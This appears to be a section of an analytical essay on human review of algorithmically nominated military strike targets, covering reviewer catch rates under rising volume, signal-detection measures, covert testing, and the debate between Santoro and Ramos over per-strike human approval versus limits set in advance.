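| Nominations a day | Catch rate | False refusal rate | Share of all nominations refused | Share of approved targets that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 84% | 4% | 12% | 1.8% |
| 60 | 48% | 8% | 12% | 5.9% |
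| 200 | 12% | 12% | 12% | 10% |

At 200 nominations a day the reviewers are refusing targets at random, but a commander who saw only the refusal rate would conclude that nothing had changed. With the full table, the commander could cap daily nominations at the highest volume where the catch rate is still acceptable.

The catch rate and the false refusal rate can also rise or fall together because reviewers have become more cautious or more lenient, without getting better or worse at telling wrong nominations from correct ones. *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026) recommends separating changes in caution from changes in this ability with signal detection theory, a method that Berger and colleagues also use. For an approval step, sensitivity is z(catch rate) − z(false refusal rate), where z converts each percentage into a position on the normal curve. Sensitivity falls from 2.7 to 1.4 to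 0 in the table. If it stayed constant while both rates rose, the reviewers would only have become more cautious, and an instruction about when to refuse might be enough to correct them. A drop in sensitivity calls for better evidence, more time or more training.

A small test gives only a rough estimate of how often a reviewer catches errors. A reviewer who catches eight of ten planted errors could have a true catch rate anywhere from about 49 to 94 per cent. For one who catches 40 of 50, the range is about 67 to 89 per cent. Most headquarters would therefore learn more by pooling results across reviewers than by ranking individuals. Planting errors also makes wrong nominations more common, which may keep reviewers alert, so their catch rate might fall if the tests stopped.

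Someone outside the headquarters should run the tests. *Aviation Security* (Grover, 2016), testimony to a US Senate committee, describes problems with covert tests at American airports, in which role players tried to get prohibited items past the screeners. An independent contractor's tests indicated that the results collected by the Transportation Security Administration, which employs the screeners, probably overstated their performance. Some airports had not reported required test data.

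### The case for deciding earlier

Michael Santoro, a professor of management at Santa Clara University, disputes the assumption behind all these remedies, that approving each strike is a good place for human judgment. In an article for West Point's Modern War Institute, he calls last-moment human overrides in combat "the least trustworthy and effective way to fix errors" that an algorithm makes.

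Santoro gives the example of a white van that resembles one in a vague threat report and may carry explosives or a family. Defenders of human approval say a soldier can read the context, such as how the van moves and whether its behaviour is normal for the area. Santoro replies that if these cues are systematic enough to guide a soldier, engineers can build them into a model, which will apply them without fatigue or fear. If they are not, he argues, the soldier is relying on intuition under stress. He answers the objection that every battle is new by arguing that a situation too unfamiliar for a model trained on extensive data is unlikely to be easier for one exhausted person with seconds to decide.

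He also argues that someone has to choose how many missed threats to accept to spare civilians, and that this choice should not depend on who is on shift. Commanders, lawyers and political leaders can make it in advance, through the design of the system and the rules of engagement. They can debate it, test the result and answer for it. They can set limits on area and target type in the same way. Operators would then watch for signs that the whole system was going wrong and stop it, rather than second-guess each attack. In his view, this satisfies Directive 3000.09.

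Santoro's alternative has its own weakness, because people are also bad at watching for rare breakdowns. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* adds that a monitor needs a signal that distinguishes bad actions from merely unusual ones. Drift may become visible only after several wrong attacks.

### What a rule cannot see

A rule written in advance cannot account for a family that moved into a building that morning. A weapon can check for children only if its sensors can detect them and someone thought to program the check. A reviewer can seek information that nobody planned to collect, for example by requesting another drone pass or calling a nearby unit.

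In *We Shot the Wrong People*, Ramos (2026) defends this kind of judgment from experience. In August 2009 he led a US Army Ranger platoon during a 27-hour battle in the mountains of Afghanistan. Radio intercepts indicated that the enemy was closing in, and his snipers and a machine-gun team reported seeing enemy movement. He authorised them to fire, and two Rangers were wounded. He thinks software that compared the sensor feeds and flagged contradictions might have helped, but that letting it make the decision would be a mistake. He argues that AI lacks the understanding of intent needed to tell whether a child crouching by a road is playing, hiding, injured or planting a bomb.

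His story is evidence that reports can agree and still be wrong, and that a reviewer needs some way to test them. It does not show that a person would have decided better than a machine, since a person made the mistake. Santoro's argument has a gap on the same point. He rejects the override by an operator who is under extreme time pressure and has no more information than the system, but many reviewers of planned strikes could have more time and more information if their commanders provided them.

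Santoro is more convincing on defences against rockets and missiles. The attacker sets the pace, a delay can kill the people under attack, and an incoming rocket looks like little else in the sky. Weapons that hunt warships or radars in remote areas are also good candidates for autonomy, provided the limits on area and time keep everything else out of reach. Even Ramos accepts that autonomous weapons may work at high altitude, over open ocean and in structured airspace. Patriot in 2003 was a harder case because allied aircraft shared the sky with the missiles.

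Ramos's position is stronger for attacks on buildings, on people, and on vehicles in towns. Their status as lawful targets can change within hours, and the signs are often ambiguous. In a planned strike the attacker also sets the pace, so "machine speed" is partly a choice, and a commander can slow nominations to a rate reviewers can handle. A mobile missile launcher falls between the two. Commanders can decide in advance that launchers are worth attacking and how much civilian harm they will accept, but someone with a live picture still has to check what the launcher is parked next to.
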